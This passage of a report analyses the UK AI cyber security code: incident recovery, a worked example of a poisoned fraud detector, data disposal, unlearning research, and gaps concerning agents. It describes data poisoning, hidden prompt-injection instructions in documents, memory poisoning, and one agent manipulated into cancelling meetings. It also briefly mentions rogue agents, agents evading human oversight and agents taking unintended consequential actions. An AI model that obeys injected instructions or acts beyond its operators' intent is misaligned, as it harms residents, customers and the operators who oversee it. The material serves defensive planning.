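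A classifier that reads a language model's internal numbers is less reliable than this kind of check. It may miss new kinds of attack because it learns from the hidden instructions its developers collected, and it can raise a false alarm when an honest question resembles an injection. A company that adapts an open language model has to retest the classifier after each round of training, because training changes the numbers it reads. The company can use the classifier as an extra source of alerts, but shouldn't lower a risk rating because of it.

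### Incident and recovery plans

Three provisions from other principles cover what happens after an alert. Provision 6.5 requires Developers and System Operators to "create, test and maintain" an incident management plan and a recovery plan for the AI system. Provision 5.3 requires System Operators to tailor their disaster recovery plans to attacks aimed at AI. Provision 5.3.1 recommends that they ensure a known good state can be restored, meaning a saved version of the model, data and configuration that they trust to be uncompromised. It is odd that this is only a recommendation, because a recovery plan can hardly pass the testing required by 6.5 without a saved version to restore.

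Most organisations already have an incident plan for ordinary software. An AI version needs some additions:

- events that count as an AI incident, such as a false planning status in an answer or a sharp fall in the number of frauds caught;
- the people with the right skills, including an outside specialist if nobody on the staff understands the model;
- what to save before anyone changes the system, including the live model, prompts, thresholds and logs;
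- a way to find the cause.

For a chatbot, Sotiropoulos wants the investigators to determine whether the problem comes from a model update, hostile input or a wrong setting. The council can repeat the failed question several times with one change, such as removing the previous prompt or one document. If the false answer disappears only when a particular document is missing, the investigators know to examine that document.

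The recovery plan should state what the organisation will restore, in what order, and which tests the system must pass before it goes live again. Ordinary backups are a poor basis for recovering a poisoned model. The model may have been learning from bad data for months, so the newest backup, which is usually the best one after a disk failure, is probably the worst. If the fraud company keeps only its last three versions, all of them may be poisoned.

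To test the plan, the company can restore an old version on a spare server, rescore some known payments and compare the results with the original scores. An assessor should ask for the date and result of the last test. The council can practise restoring its prompt, documents and settings, but it can restore an older model only while the supplier still offers it.

### Recovering from a poisoned fraud detector

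Suppose the fraudsters' plan has worked. They spent months making harmless £19.99 payments at three in the morning, and the company trained its detector on them. All figures here are illustrative.

**Detect.** On 16 November, a bank reports 60 confirmed thefts of £19.99 each, all at about 3 a.m. and all with scores below 0.10. The drift monitor has raised no alarm because the index for the whole population is only 0.004.

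**Contain.** The same day, the banks add a fixed rule that holds small night-time payments to new payees. The company stops retraining and blocks new data from entering the training store. It saves copies of the live model and the logs before changing anything else, because it will need them to work out what happened.

To find the **last known good state**, the company builds 300 test thefts from the confirmed cases and runs them through every stored version. It also uses its provenance records to search each training set for the accounts behind the harmless payments.

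| Version | Trained on | Test thefts caught | Suspicious accounts in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3 July | 246 (82%) | 0 |
| 6.1 | 7 August | 243 (81%) | 12 |
| 6.2 | 4 September | 165 (55%) | 90 |
| 6.3 | 2 October | 63 (21%) | 210 |
| 6.4 | 6 November | 27 (9%) | 340 |

The last known good state is version 6.0. Version 6.1 does nearly as well in the test, but its training data already contains 12 of the suspicious accounts, which may have weakened it in ways that the 300 test cases don't reveal.

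Version 6.0 is more than four months old and was not trained on the frauds that have appeared since. If the company restores it alone, thieves using newer methods will have an easier time. As a temporary measure, the company could run versions 6.0 and 6.4 together and use the higher of the two scores. The poisoning made 6.4 score certain thefts too low, but it doesn't affect the scores from 6.0. The banks will have more false alarms until the replacement is ready.

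The company retrains the model from version 6.0's weights, because version 6.4's weights still reflect the poisoned data. It removes the suspicious accounts from the training data and corrects the labels on the confirmed thefts. It shouldn't delete every small night-time payment, since the new model would have no examples of legitimate ones and might flag night-shift workers buying breakfast. Before release, the new version has to pass the usual security tests, catch the 300 test thefts and let legitimate night-time payments through.

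**Telling customers.** The banks need a first message on 16 November, before the company knows the full cause, so they can add the fixed rule. A second message should give the affected versions and dates, and list the past payments that version 6.0 would have flagged but the later versions did not. The banks can then look for victims who haven't noticed a missing £19.99.

Provision 10.3 recommends this kind of support for End-users and Affected Entities during and after an incident, with a documented process that the parties agree in contracts. Sotiropoulos adds that the fraud company should have experts who can explain wrong predictions and advise the banks on changing thresholds. A contract can set out the process for the banks, but residents don't sign one to use the council's chatbot, and account holders have none with the fraud company. The council could instead publish its process on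 the chatbot's web page, and the banks' contracts could state who will contact account holders.

### Reporting to the authorities

None of the code's 72 provisions requires an organisation to report an AI incident to a regulator, the NCSC or the police, but the law may. For instance, if an incident exposes personal data, UK data protection law generally gives the organisation 72 hours to notify the Information Commission, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The incident plan should list such duties so that staff don't have to look them up during an attack.

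The gap matters most when an AI agent damages someone else's system. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's booking system, and the company running the agent doesn't tell the hospital until four months later. If the hospital deletes its logs after 90 days, it may have little evidence left to examine.

The UK code would do little to speed up the warning. It is mainly about attacks on AI systems, whereas here the AI system does the damage. Provision 10.3 covers End-users, who use the system, and Affected Entities, who are only indirectly affected by it. The hospital is neither, at least on a natural reading. The hospital also has no contract with the agent's operator that could have set out a process.

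In September, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about several incidents over the summer in which AI agents took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had each reported some of these incidents. In each case, the operators set a task and left the agent to work for hours or days with little or no further human involvement.

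The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025 (House of Commons, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025)). Clause 15 covers how regulated organisations report incidents. In committee on 5 February 2026, the shadow minister Ben Spencer proposed an amendment that would require reports to state whether an incident involved a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system, even if the harm was prevented (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15* (2026)).

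The government took up a similar idea in October, when the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. They would also look at protecting essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, from AI systems that evade human oversight. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute are working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Such incidents could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

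An amendment followed on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as helping the government understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as a much broader power that could let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier.

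Smith expected the debate on 26 October to be Parliament's only real chance to examine the clause, and objects that the government added it at the last substantial stage for amendments. Secondary legislation will supply the details, so the promised consultation with industry may answer part of this objection. But Parliament can normally only accept or reject secondary legislation, not amend it, so the debate on the clause itself matters more than usual.

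The bill is therefore not yet a substitute for a reporting duty in the code. Until the secondary legislation exists, an organisation can't know which AI incidents it would have to report, to whom or how quickly. The duties may also never apply to a council's planning chatbot, since the bill is aimed at essential services and their suppliers. The council can still name the NCSC in its incident plan and decide in advance which incidents it will report voluntarily.

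## Disposal of models and data (Principle 13)

Logs, backups and old model versions help an organisation recover from an attack, but they still hold sensitive data after the system is shut down. Principle 13 sets two requirements for this last stage. Provision 13.1 applies when an organisation hands a model or dataset to someone else, and 13.2 applies when it shuts a system down.

The 2024 draft had no principle on disposal. According to the *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), DSIT added one partly because respondents asked for end-of-life requirements, though fewer than 15% of those who answered the question on gaps asked for them. DSIT also wanted to match international work. The UK had supported a Council of Europe declaration that refers to the OECD's definition of the AI lifecycle, which can include end of life. Because the principle came out of the consultation, respondents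 never saw its wording, which may explain why 13.1 is so awkward.

### Reading the two provisions

Under 13.1, an organisation that decides to "transfer or share ownership" of training data or a model shall involve Data Custodians and "securely dispose of these assets". Taken literally, this would require the fraud company to destroy its detector to sell it. ETSI kept the phrase in EN 304 223 and made only minor edits to the sentence explaining it, which says disposal protects against security issues that can pass from one AI system to another.

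The phrase can sensibly mean two things. If the company sells the detector outright, it can deliver the files, wait for the buyer to confirm that the hashes match, and then delete its own copies. If it shares ownership, it keeps a copy, so disposal can only apply to material the other party shouldn't receive, such as passwords or customers' records. Sotiropoulos avoids the difficulty by writing about "securely transferring or deleting" the assets. He also wants Data Custodians to approve each action, whereas the code only requires the organisation to involve them.

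Suppose the company sells the detector and its training set to a payment processor, and one of the four banks refuses to share its payment records with the buyer. The company can remove that bank's records from the dataset before delivery, but the detector was already trained on them. The company should also leave out the poisoned versions 6.1 to 6.4, or at least label them, so that the buyer doesn't build on one by accident.

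Provision 13.2 requires an organisation that decommissions a model or system to involve Data Custodians and securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". It doesn't mention model weights. Weights are arguably a kind of data, but DSIT lists training data and model weights separately in 5.4.2, so a company could keep a retired model's weights and still claim to comply. In his fraud example, Sotiropoulos includes the weights in what should be deleted. Deleting them is safer, because a model can reveal some of its training data and a thief can use old weights to practise attacks on the model's successor. An organisation that keeps the weights should do so deliberately.

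### Finding every copy

Disposal starts with the asset inventory, but there tend to be copies that the inventory doesn't list. The fraud company might find old versions of the detector in nightly backups, in download caches on engineers' laptops and on the spare server it used to practise recovery. Banks that run the detector themselves have copies too. Any model that the company trained from the detector's weights also counts as a copy.

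The Data Custodian then decides which items to delete, transfer or keep. The decision depends on retention periods, open complaints and court cases, so it makes sense to ask the legal and records staff before deleting anything. The organisation then chooses a method for each item, checks that it worked and records the result.

### Overwriting, destroying keys and destroying hardware

Sotiropoulos points to NIST's 2014 guidelines on erasing storage, which Chandramouli and Hibbard's revision, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), replaced in September 2025. According to NIST's announcement, also titled *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), the new edition concentrates on how to run an erasure programme and leaves most techniques to other standards. It still gives detailed advice on destroying encryption keys.

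The July 2025 draft by Chandramouli and Hibbard sets out three levels of data sanitization. "Clear" prevents simple recovery through the device's normal interface. "Purge" prevents even laboratory recovery but may leave the device usable, while "destroy" prevents laboratory recovery and makes the device unusable. The table applies the draft's advice to a cloud customer.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness | Can a cloud customer do it? |
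|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | Writes harmless data over the old data | Misses areas that the drive hides from its user | Not reliably, because the customer can't reach the physical drive |
| Built-in erase command | Makes the drive erase all its storage, including hidden areas | Depends on the manufacturer having built it properly | No |
| Destroying the encryption key | Leaves only scrambled data | Fails if a copy of the key or an unencrypted copy of the data survives | Yes, if the customer controls the key |
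| Physical destruction | Melts, burns or disintegrates the device | Nobody can reuse the device | No, only the provider can |

Overwriting is weakest on flash storage, which most laptops now use. A drive may contain 1,024 gigabytes but make only 900 available to the user, and it moves data around to spread the wear. Old data can therefore survive in the other 124 gigabytes, however often the user overwrites the rest. Some organisations used to overwrite disks as many as 39 times, but the draft advises against this because it adds very little protection. The draft also warns that shredding is now adequate only for the least sensitive data, since even a small fragment of a modern device can hold a lot of data.

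Destroying the key takes a fraction of a second, however much data there is. BitRaser, which sells erasure software, reports that the final edition calls for a security strength of at least 128 bits. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. A computer testing a trillion a second would need around 10¹⁹ years to get through them all, so an attacker would look for a forgotten copy of the key instead. The method also fails if someone turned on encryption only after storing sensitive data, because unencrypted remnants may still be on the drive.

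For cloud storage, the draft says that destroying the encryption key may be the only viable way to purge data. A customer who lets the provider manage the keys may not be able to do that, so the council has to arrange control of its keys before it stores anything. Using separate keys for separate kinds of data also helps, because the council can then destroy the key for its conversation logs and still read the file on an unresolved incident.

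### A checklist for closing the council's chatbot

Suppose the council closes its chatbot on 31 March 2027. The dates are illustrative and follow from the retention periods the council has already set.

| Date | Step | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Tell residents about the closure; the records team lists what to keep, including evidence for complaints, information requests and court cases | The list covers every item in the asset inventory |
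| 31 March | Replace the chat page with links to the planning register and the booking form | Nobody can open a new chat |
| 31 March | Cancel the API key and the chatbot's booking login | Requests that use either one fail |
| 1 April | Delete the embeddings, stored passages and copied documents, including those on test systems | A search of the chatbot's storage for a known phrase finds nothing |
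| 1 April | Delete the live system prompt and settings; move the log of prompt changes to the records team | The old settings no longer load |
| 30 April | Ask the supplier to confirm that it has deleted the last questions, which it keeps for 30 days | Written confirmation arrives |
| 29 June | Destroy the key to the conversations, which the council keeps for 90 days | An attempt to open a backup copy fails |
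| 31 March 2028 | Delete the remaining metadata, document identifiers and records of tool calls, which the council keeps for a year | The records team signs the final entry |

The original planning documents must stay in the planning records system because the council still needs them after the chatbot closes. A hurried clean-up could easily delete them along with the copies.

If the backups use the same key as the conversations, they become unreadable on 29 June too. Without control of that key, the council would have to wait for its backups to expire, which would take until 3 August if each lasts 35 days. Some cloud services delay deleting a key so that customers can undo a mistake, in which case the council should repeat its check after the delay.

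According to BitRaser, a certificate of erasure includes the device's serial number, the method, the tool and its version, and the person who verified the result. A cloud customer doesn't have the serial number, so the council can instead record the key's identifier, the time of deletion and the provider's log entry. This is weaker evidence than a certificate for a melted drive, because the council has to trust that the provider kept no other copy of the key.

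### Why a model keeps what it learned from deleted data

Imagine a very simple model that predicts the next payment by taking the average of past ones. It has seen payments of £10, £20 and £60, so it predicts £30. If the company deletes the £60 record from its files, the model still predicts £30. The company can correct the prediction to £15, but only by using the record it wants to forget:

(3 × 30 − 60) / 2 = 15.

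A neural network has no such easy correction. In the basic form of training, each example changes the weights slightly:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient.

The gradient is the direction in which the model's error on that example would grow fastest. It depends on the old weights, which depend on every earlier example. Without one early payment, every later change to the weights would have been slightly different, so the company can't just subtract that payment's effect after training.

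Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular data without retraining the whole model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue for a strict definition. If *F* is the data to forget, the unlearned model should be nearly indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch without *F*:

distance(unlearned model, model retrained without *F*) ≤ *τ*,

where *τ* is a tolerance set in advance. Training involves chance, so the comparison is between the range of models that each procedure could produce, and not between two particular files.

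Yoon and colleagues point out that many methods sold as unlearning for language models instead train the model to refuse certain questions, make particular answers less likely or put a filter in front of the model. Many tests count wrong answers and refusals as forgetting. But a model that had never seen the data might still guess some answers from general knowledge, so a model that refuses every question would differ from it. A model can also keep skills it learned from the data. For example, a model trained on unauthorised solutions to maths problems may stop repeating those solutions but still be better at maths because of them.

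### How much unlearning removes

Early evidence on unlearning was discouraging. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) describes an attack that recovered at least 88% of the model's original accuracy for every unlearning method tested. This result applies to information learned in initial training, in cases where the model still performed well on other tasks after unlearning.

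*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a model recovers forgotten material. A six-billion-parameter model scored 78.9% on the material before unlearning and between 66% and 71% after one common unlearning method, depending on the settings. A single round of training on the forgotten material raised the score to about 77%. This is the worst case, and someone who already has the material has less need to extract it from the model. Training on other data also restored the knowledge, but more slowly.

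Compression can undo unlearning without any new training. People often compress language models by quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values (16 for 4-bit compression). *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that in one eight-billion-parameter model, unlearning typically changes each weight by around 0.000001, while the permitted values are about 0.00084 apart. A change more than 800 times smaller than the gap will rarely affect the rounding. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that with standard unlearning methods, over 99.9% of weights rounded to the same value as before unlearning, and that compression restored more than 80% of the forgotten knowledge in some settings.

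*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods and found that models could pass a deletion check at 16 bits and then reveal the content when compressed to 4 bits. Compression to 8 bits did not have this effect. None of the methods combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to 4-bit compression. Auditors should therefore test the version that customers will run.

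Some newer unlearning methods do better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, with its method, a model remembered no more of a set of books after 4-bit compression than before it. On news articles, the model's score for word-for-word recall rose from 1.10 to 5.79 and its score for knowledge of the content from 19.37 to 28.80, so some of the forgetting was lost. *Forgetting That Sticks* presents a method whose effect became stronger under compression, and Xu and colleagues found one case of targeted forgetting that they couldn't reverse. Real removal may therefore be possible, but surviving compression doesn't prove it, because further training might still bring the information back.

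The fraud company's detector is small enough to retrain, so the company can go back to a version that predates the unwanted data and train from there without it. The council can't do this with its supplier's model, so it relies on the supplier's promise not to train on residents' questions.

### Orders to delete models

Regulators can also demand that a company delete the model itself. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to pay $1.5 million and destroy any models built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' consent. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed in 2023 to delete the images from its facial recognition system and the models developed from them.

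These cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the FTC could have forced deletion on a company that contested it. They also don't bind the UK regulator. Still, a UK company would be unwise to assume that deleting an unlawful dataset will always be enough, particularly when the evidence that unlearning works is mixed.

Training logs limit the loss from such an order, just as they help to trace a poisoned source. If the fraud company had to delete every model trained on one bank's payments, it could use its logs to identify the versions trained without those payments and keep them.

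### Reasons to keep material

A court can require an organisation to keep data it would normally delete, an obligation lawyers call a legal hold. On 13 May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations as evidence in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers. The order covered conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI usually erases within 30 days, and the API data of many business customers. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep what it had already saved.

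An order like this could make the council's privacy notice false, because the notice tells residents that the supplier keeps their questions for 30 days. The contract should require the supplier to tell the council about any legal hold that affects the council's data, if the law allows.

Organisations may also need old models to investigate attacks discovered later, as the fraud company did with the £19.99 thefts. They may need these models even after shutting down the system, since a bank may discover missing money months after the detector is shut down.

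Anthropic went further in November 2025, when it committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It wants researchers to be able to study past models, recognises that some users value particular models, and mentions that models might have morally relevant interests. The commitment doesn't breach the wording of 13.2, which omits weights, but it conflicts with Sotiropoulos's advice to delete them. It also leaves Anthropic with a growing archive to protect from theft.

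The word "applicable" in 13.2 can reasonably be read to cover everything the organisation no longer has a specific reason to keep, which would reconcile retention with disposal. Possible future usefulness wouldn't count as a specific reason, and it wouldn't satisfy data protection law for personal data either.

When the fraud company retires its detector, it could keep the weights and the collection log for two years after the last bank stops using it, and delete the payment records after 13 months as usual. It would store the weights offline, encrypted with a separate key, restrict access to two named people, and destroy the key on a date set in advance. If a court case begins before then, the company would suspend deletion only for the items the case covers. An assessor can then check whether the company has kept anything past its deletion date without a new decision to keep it.

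## Which provisions go beyond ordinary software security

DSIT calls the AI code an addendum to the government's code for software, so a team that already follows good software practice needs to know which provisions it probably meets and which will take new work. Provision 13.2 adds little, because any competent software team already deletes the data of a system it retires. But few software teams have ever logged the source and date of every web page that went into a product, as provisions 8.2 and 8.2.1 expect for training data.

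### The baseline

DSIT's *Software Security Code of Practice* is a voluntary code for companies that sell software to other organisations. Its 14 principles fall under four themes: secure design and development, the security of the build environment (where a vendor turns code into a finished product), secure deployment and maintenance, and communication with customers. For example, vendors should test updates before release, publish a way to report flaws, and give a year's notice before ending support for a product.

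DSIT published this code on 7 May 2025, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK government publishes Software Security Code of Practice for software vendors* (2025), so the AI code was an addendum to a draft for its first three months. The software code now has a self-assessment form that breaks each principle into claims a vendor can support with evidence. The AI code has no such form.

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) is more detailed. Version 1.1 has 19 practices, divided into 42 tasks, for preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. NIST released a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025 and planned to finish it by 31 March 2026, but in May the project page still listed 1.1 as the final version.

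Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, extended version 1.1 to AI. Their document, SP 800-218A, labels every task that was not in the original, so it offers an independent check on what counts as an addition. Of its 48 tasks, 10 have no AI additions, 32 are existing tasks with extra advice or notes, and six are new. The new ones are to:

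- protect training data;
- protect model weights;
- check training data for poisoning;
- track where training data came from;
- include adversarial examples in training and testing;
- monitor development environments for suspicious activity.

SP 800-218A leaves out deployment and operation, so it is little help in classifying provisions on human oversight or live monitoring.

### Sorting the 72 provisions

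A provision is "unchanged" if a competent software team that follows the baseline would already do what it describes, "adapted" if the team would have to extend something it already does to cover AI, and "new" if the team does nothing comparable. The baseline has little on how to run software, so the classification of provisions such as 12.1, on logging, relies on what competent teams normally do.

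| Class | Provisions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.1.1, 1.2.1, 2.5.1 | Teams already fit training to roles, circulate security news and encourage staff to report problems |
| Unchanged | 2.6 | Least privilege applies to any program |
| Unchanged | 2.7, 3.3, 6.6 | Supplier checks and cloud contracts work the same way for any service |
| Unchanged | 3.1.1, 3.1.3, 3.4 | Teams already review risks after changes, weigh the cost of controls and monitor infrastructure |
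| Unchanged | 4.4, 8.1 | Teams already check a design against its security requirements and record decisions |
| Unchanged | 5.3.1 | Restoring a trusted version is the purpose of any backup |
| Unchanged | 7.1, 7.2, 7.2.1 | The SSDF already covers secure supply chains and written reasons for relaxing a security requirement |
| Unchanged | 8.1.2 | A hash works on any file |
| Unchanged | 6.4, 10.2, 10.2.2, 10.3, 11.1, 11.3 | Good vendors already offer a disclosure policy, instructions, patches, notices, help after incidents and versioned APIs |
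| Unchanged | 12.1, 13.2 | Teams already log activity and delete a retired system's data |
| Adapted | 1.1, 1.2, 1.2.2 | Existing training has to cover attacks on AI |
| Adapted | 2.1, 2.1.1, 3.1 | Requirements and threat models have to cover training data and attacks such as poisoning |
| Adapted | 2.2, 9.1, 9.2, 9.2.1, 9.3, 11.2 | Design and testing have to allow for a model that resists an attack once and fails the next time |
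| Adapted | 2.3, 5.1, 5.2, 8.1.1 | Records have to include models, datasets and prompts |
| Adapted | 2.4, 7.2.2 | Component checks have to cover AI risks, and users see why the operator chose a weak component |
| Adapted | 5.4, 5.4.2, 6.1, 6.2, 6.3 | Access controls have to cover training data, weights and copying through queries |
| Adapted | 3.2, 4.5, 7.4, 10.1, 10.2.1 | Notices have to cover unfixable flaws, misuse, retraining and changes in behaviour |
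| Adapted | 5.3, 6.5, 11.1.1 | Recovery plans have to cover poisoned models and flaws that have no patch |
| Adapted | 12.2, 12.4 | Monitoring has to detect drift |
| Adapted | 13.1 | A model can carry traces of its training data to a new owner |
| New | 2.5 | An ordinary program doesn't absorb sensitive records while a team builds it |
| New | 3.1.2 | A team can delete unused code, but not an unwanted ability of a model |
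| New | 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 | The baseline doesn't ask people to check a program's individual outputs |
| New | 5.4.1 | Training data determines behaviour, so it needs checks before use |
| New | 7.3 | Reading a model's files doesn't show how it will behave |
| New | 8.2, 8.2.1 | Ordinary software doesn't learn from public data that a stranger may have altered |
| New | 8.3 | A sentence of plain English can change how the whole system behaves |
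| New | 9.4, 9.4.1 | Answers can reveal training data or give a user hidden influence |
| New | 12.3 | An ordinary program has no learned internal states to monitor |

| Class | Provisions | Containing "shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| Adapted | 34 | 27 | 7 |
| New | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 72 | 49 | 23 |

About a third of the code's provisions restate ordinary practice, nearly half extend it, and 18% are new. In SP 800-218A, about a fifth of the tasks have no AI additions, two thirds extend an existing task, and an eighth are new. Tasks and provisions differ in size, so the comparison is rough, but in both documents most of the AI material builds on existing practice.

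Seven of the 13 new provisions are only recommendations, compared with 16 of the other 59. A recommendation makes sense for monitoring internal states, because the methods are unreliable, but less so for provision 8.2.1, because a program that collects web pages can record the address and date with almost no extra work.

The totals follow the published wording. In its consultation response, the UK government said it had changed provision 3.4 to a "shall", but the published provision still uses "should".

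### Disputed cases

Three of the new provisions could reasonably count as adapted. Turning off unused functions (3.1.2) is old advice, and SP 800-218A adds nothing specific about it, although the advice doesn't work on a model's general abilities. SP 800-218A treats the testing of acquired models (7.3) as part of the existing task of checking third-party components. It counts as new here because software teams rarely repeat a publisher's own measurements of a component. Provision 8.3 has the weakest case for being new, because a good team already keeps configuration files under version control and could store the system prompt there too.

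Three adapted provisions could also count as new. NIST had to add tasks for protecting training data and model weights, which suggests that 5.4 and 5.4.2 are new. But a competent team can protect the data and weights with the same access controls it already uses for customer databases and secret keys. Provision 2.2 is harder to classify because teams have long designed software to withstand malicious input, but their usual methods can't fully stop prompt injection.

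The code has 10 to 16 new provisions, depending on how many of these six cases count as new. Even 16 is less than a quarter of the code's provisions.

The baseline is also changing. The draft *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) includes a practice on reliable updates, preferably with customers controlling when they install them. If the draft becomes final, the baseline will support provision 11.3 more firmly, and provision 7.4 may look less like an adaptation.

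### The complaint that the code repeats existing practice

Some opponents in the 2024 consultation saw no need for a new standard. A few respondents said Principle 4, 7, 8 or 12 was too burdensome. Others found the number of government cyber security codes confusing.

Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about costs and other effects, 62% expected some and 15% expected none. The UK government replied that a successful attack would cost more than good security. Very few respondents gave figures, and the government's reply included none, so the size of the extra cost is unknown.

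Mishcon de Reya's *A review of the UK Government AI security guidance* (2025) is broadly positive about the implementation guide, but warns that smaller organisations, especially start-ups, may find the controls difficult. It also points out that an organisation can comply fully with a standard and still have poor security, a particular danger where compliance and security share a budget. For example, if the fraud company has £40,000 and spends £20,000 writing up provisions it already meets, it can't afford the £25,000 checks for poisoned data.

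The complaint about repetition is fair for up to 25 provisions, but only if the organisation already follows the baseline. The fraud company sells software, so it could reuse evidence from the software code's self-assessment form. A bank that only buys the detector isn't a software vendor. The software code has no logging provision that applies to the bank, so 12.1 isn't a repetition for it, even if logging is a familiar practice.

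DSIT could reduce the burden by labelling its additions, as Booth and colleagues did. Until it does, an organisation can use the sorting table to identify the unchanged provisions, collect its existing evidence for them, and spend most of its time on the other 47.

### The complaint that the code is too thin

Other respondents wanted the code to have more detail. Of 107 respondents, 45% said it had enough detail to improve AI security, 32% said it didn't and 23% didn't know. The UK government called the 45% a majority, although it is less than half. Even among those who answered yes and explained their view, the most common request was for more detail.

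The government responded mainly with the implementation guide and kept most of the detail out of the code to avoid being prescriptive. It also removed parts of the draft, including fixed time periods for training and several provisions on security testing. Respondents had found the testing provisions too prescriptive, and there was no international framework for red teaming.

OWASP welcomed the guide as part of a shift from telling organisations what to do to explaining how to do it. OWASP isn't neutral, because the guide relies heavily on its work and Sotiropoulos helps lead one of its projects. Mishcon de Reya expects the example controls will need expanding once organisations have tried them and can measure the results.

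The guide provides much of the missing detail for organisations that want help, but it doesn't bind a supplier that would rather do the minimum. The lack of detail matters most for the new provisions, because a software team can use its experience to fill gaps in those carried over from ordinary software security. For example, the team knows what a disclosure policy looks like but probably doesn't know how many attempts a test for leaked training data needs.

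Half of the 100 respondents to another question wanted further provisions. Many of their suggestions concerned ethics, bias or safety, which DSIT had deliberately left out. The gaps that have become more important since then concern AI agents.

### What the code leaves out about agents

An AI agent plans a series of steps and carries them out through other software, often with little supervision. None of the 72 provisions mentions agents. On 9 December 2025, the day after ETSI adopted the European version of the Code, OWASP (2025) published a list of the top ten security risks for agents, drawn up with more than 100 contributors.

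Sotiropoulos chaired that project. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the ten risks that the table compares with the code.

| OWASP's risk | Nearest provisions | What the code leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | 2.2 | Any mention of hidden instructions |
| Tool misuse | 2.6 | Harmful uses of tools the agent needs |
| Identity and privilege abuse | 2.6, 6.1 | A separate identity for each agent |
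| Supply chain | 2.4, 7.1 | Tools that an agent loads while running |
| Unexpected code execution | 2.2, 2.6 | A sandbox for code that the agent writes |
| Memory and context poisoning | 5.4.1 | Checks on what an agent saves while running |
| Insecure messages between agents | 6.1 | Rules for when agents may trust each other |
| Cascading failures | 2.2, 6.5 | Limits on how far one agent's error can spread |
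| Exploiting people's trust in agents | 4.2, 4.3 | Persuasive explanations for harmful actions |
| Rogue agents | 12.2, 12.4 | A duty to be able to stop the agent |

The code's general provisions still apply to agents, and least privilege probably does more than any other to limit the damage they can cause. The code leaves out rogue agents partly on purpose, because it covers attacks on AI systems and an agent can misbehave without an attacker.

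**Identity.** If three of the council's agents share one login, the booking system can't identify which of them cancelled an appointment, and the council can't block one without blocking all three. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC and four other agencies co-wrote, recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys. It also recommends that operators keep a register of authorised agents, refuse access to any others and issue credentials that expire when a job ends.

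The agencies also want systems to check an agent's permissions at every request. In one of their examples, a system checks a customer support agent's permissions only at start-up. After an attacker compromises the agent's scheduling component, the agent can still use functions that should need fresh approval.

The code's component checks suit software that a team chooses in advance, but an agent may find and load a tool while working. Attackers can publish malicious tools under names that resemble genuine ones, and agents tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions. A tool's output can also contain instructions for the agent. The agencies recommend a list of approved tools and versions, with descriptions in a plain, standard format.

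Some agents have a memory, where they save notes for later conversations. Sotiropoulos and colleagues warn that poisoned memory can change an agent's behaviour long after the original interaction. Suppose the council gives its chatbot a memory, and a hidden line in a planning document makes it save a fraudster's account number as the account for paying fees. The chatbot could keep giving residents that number after the council deletes the document.

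If an agent saves a note from a malicious document to its memory, restoring an earlier model wouldn't remove the note, because the memory is stored outside the model. The organisation should therefore include the memory in its known good state under provision 5.3.1. It should also record where each note came from, so that it can delete everything the agent saved from that document.

Suppose a council uses one AI agent to read documents and another to manage appointments. The document agent has no permission to cancel anything, but a hidden instruction in a document makes it ask the appointments agent to cancel all of Thursday's meetings. The appointments agent cancels them because it trusts requests from the document agent. Each agent had only the permissions it needed, so the council could believe that it had met provision 2.6.

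The agencies recommend that agents authenticate their messages to each other. Authentication would stop an outsider from posing as the document agent, but here the document agent did send the message. The council also needs a rule, enforced by ordinary software, that only the resident or an officer can confirm a cancellation.

The agencies also suggest having agents check each other's outputs. They give no evidence of how well this works, and two agents built on the same model may both follow the same malicious instruction. They acknowledge that methods for evaluating agents' security are still immature. For now, they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, which would rule out an agent that freezes bank accounts.

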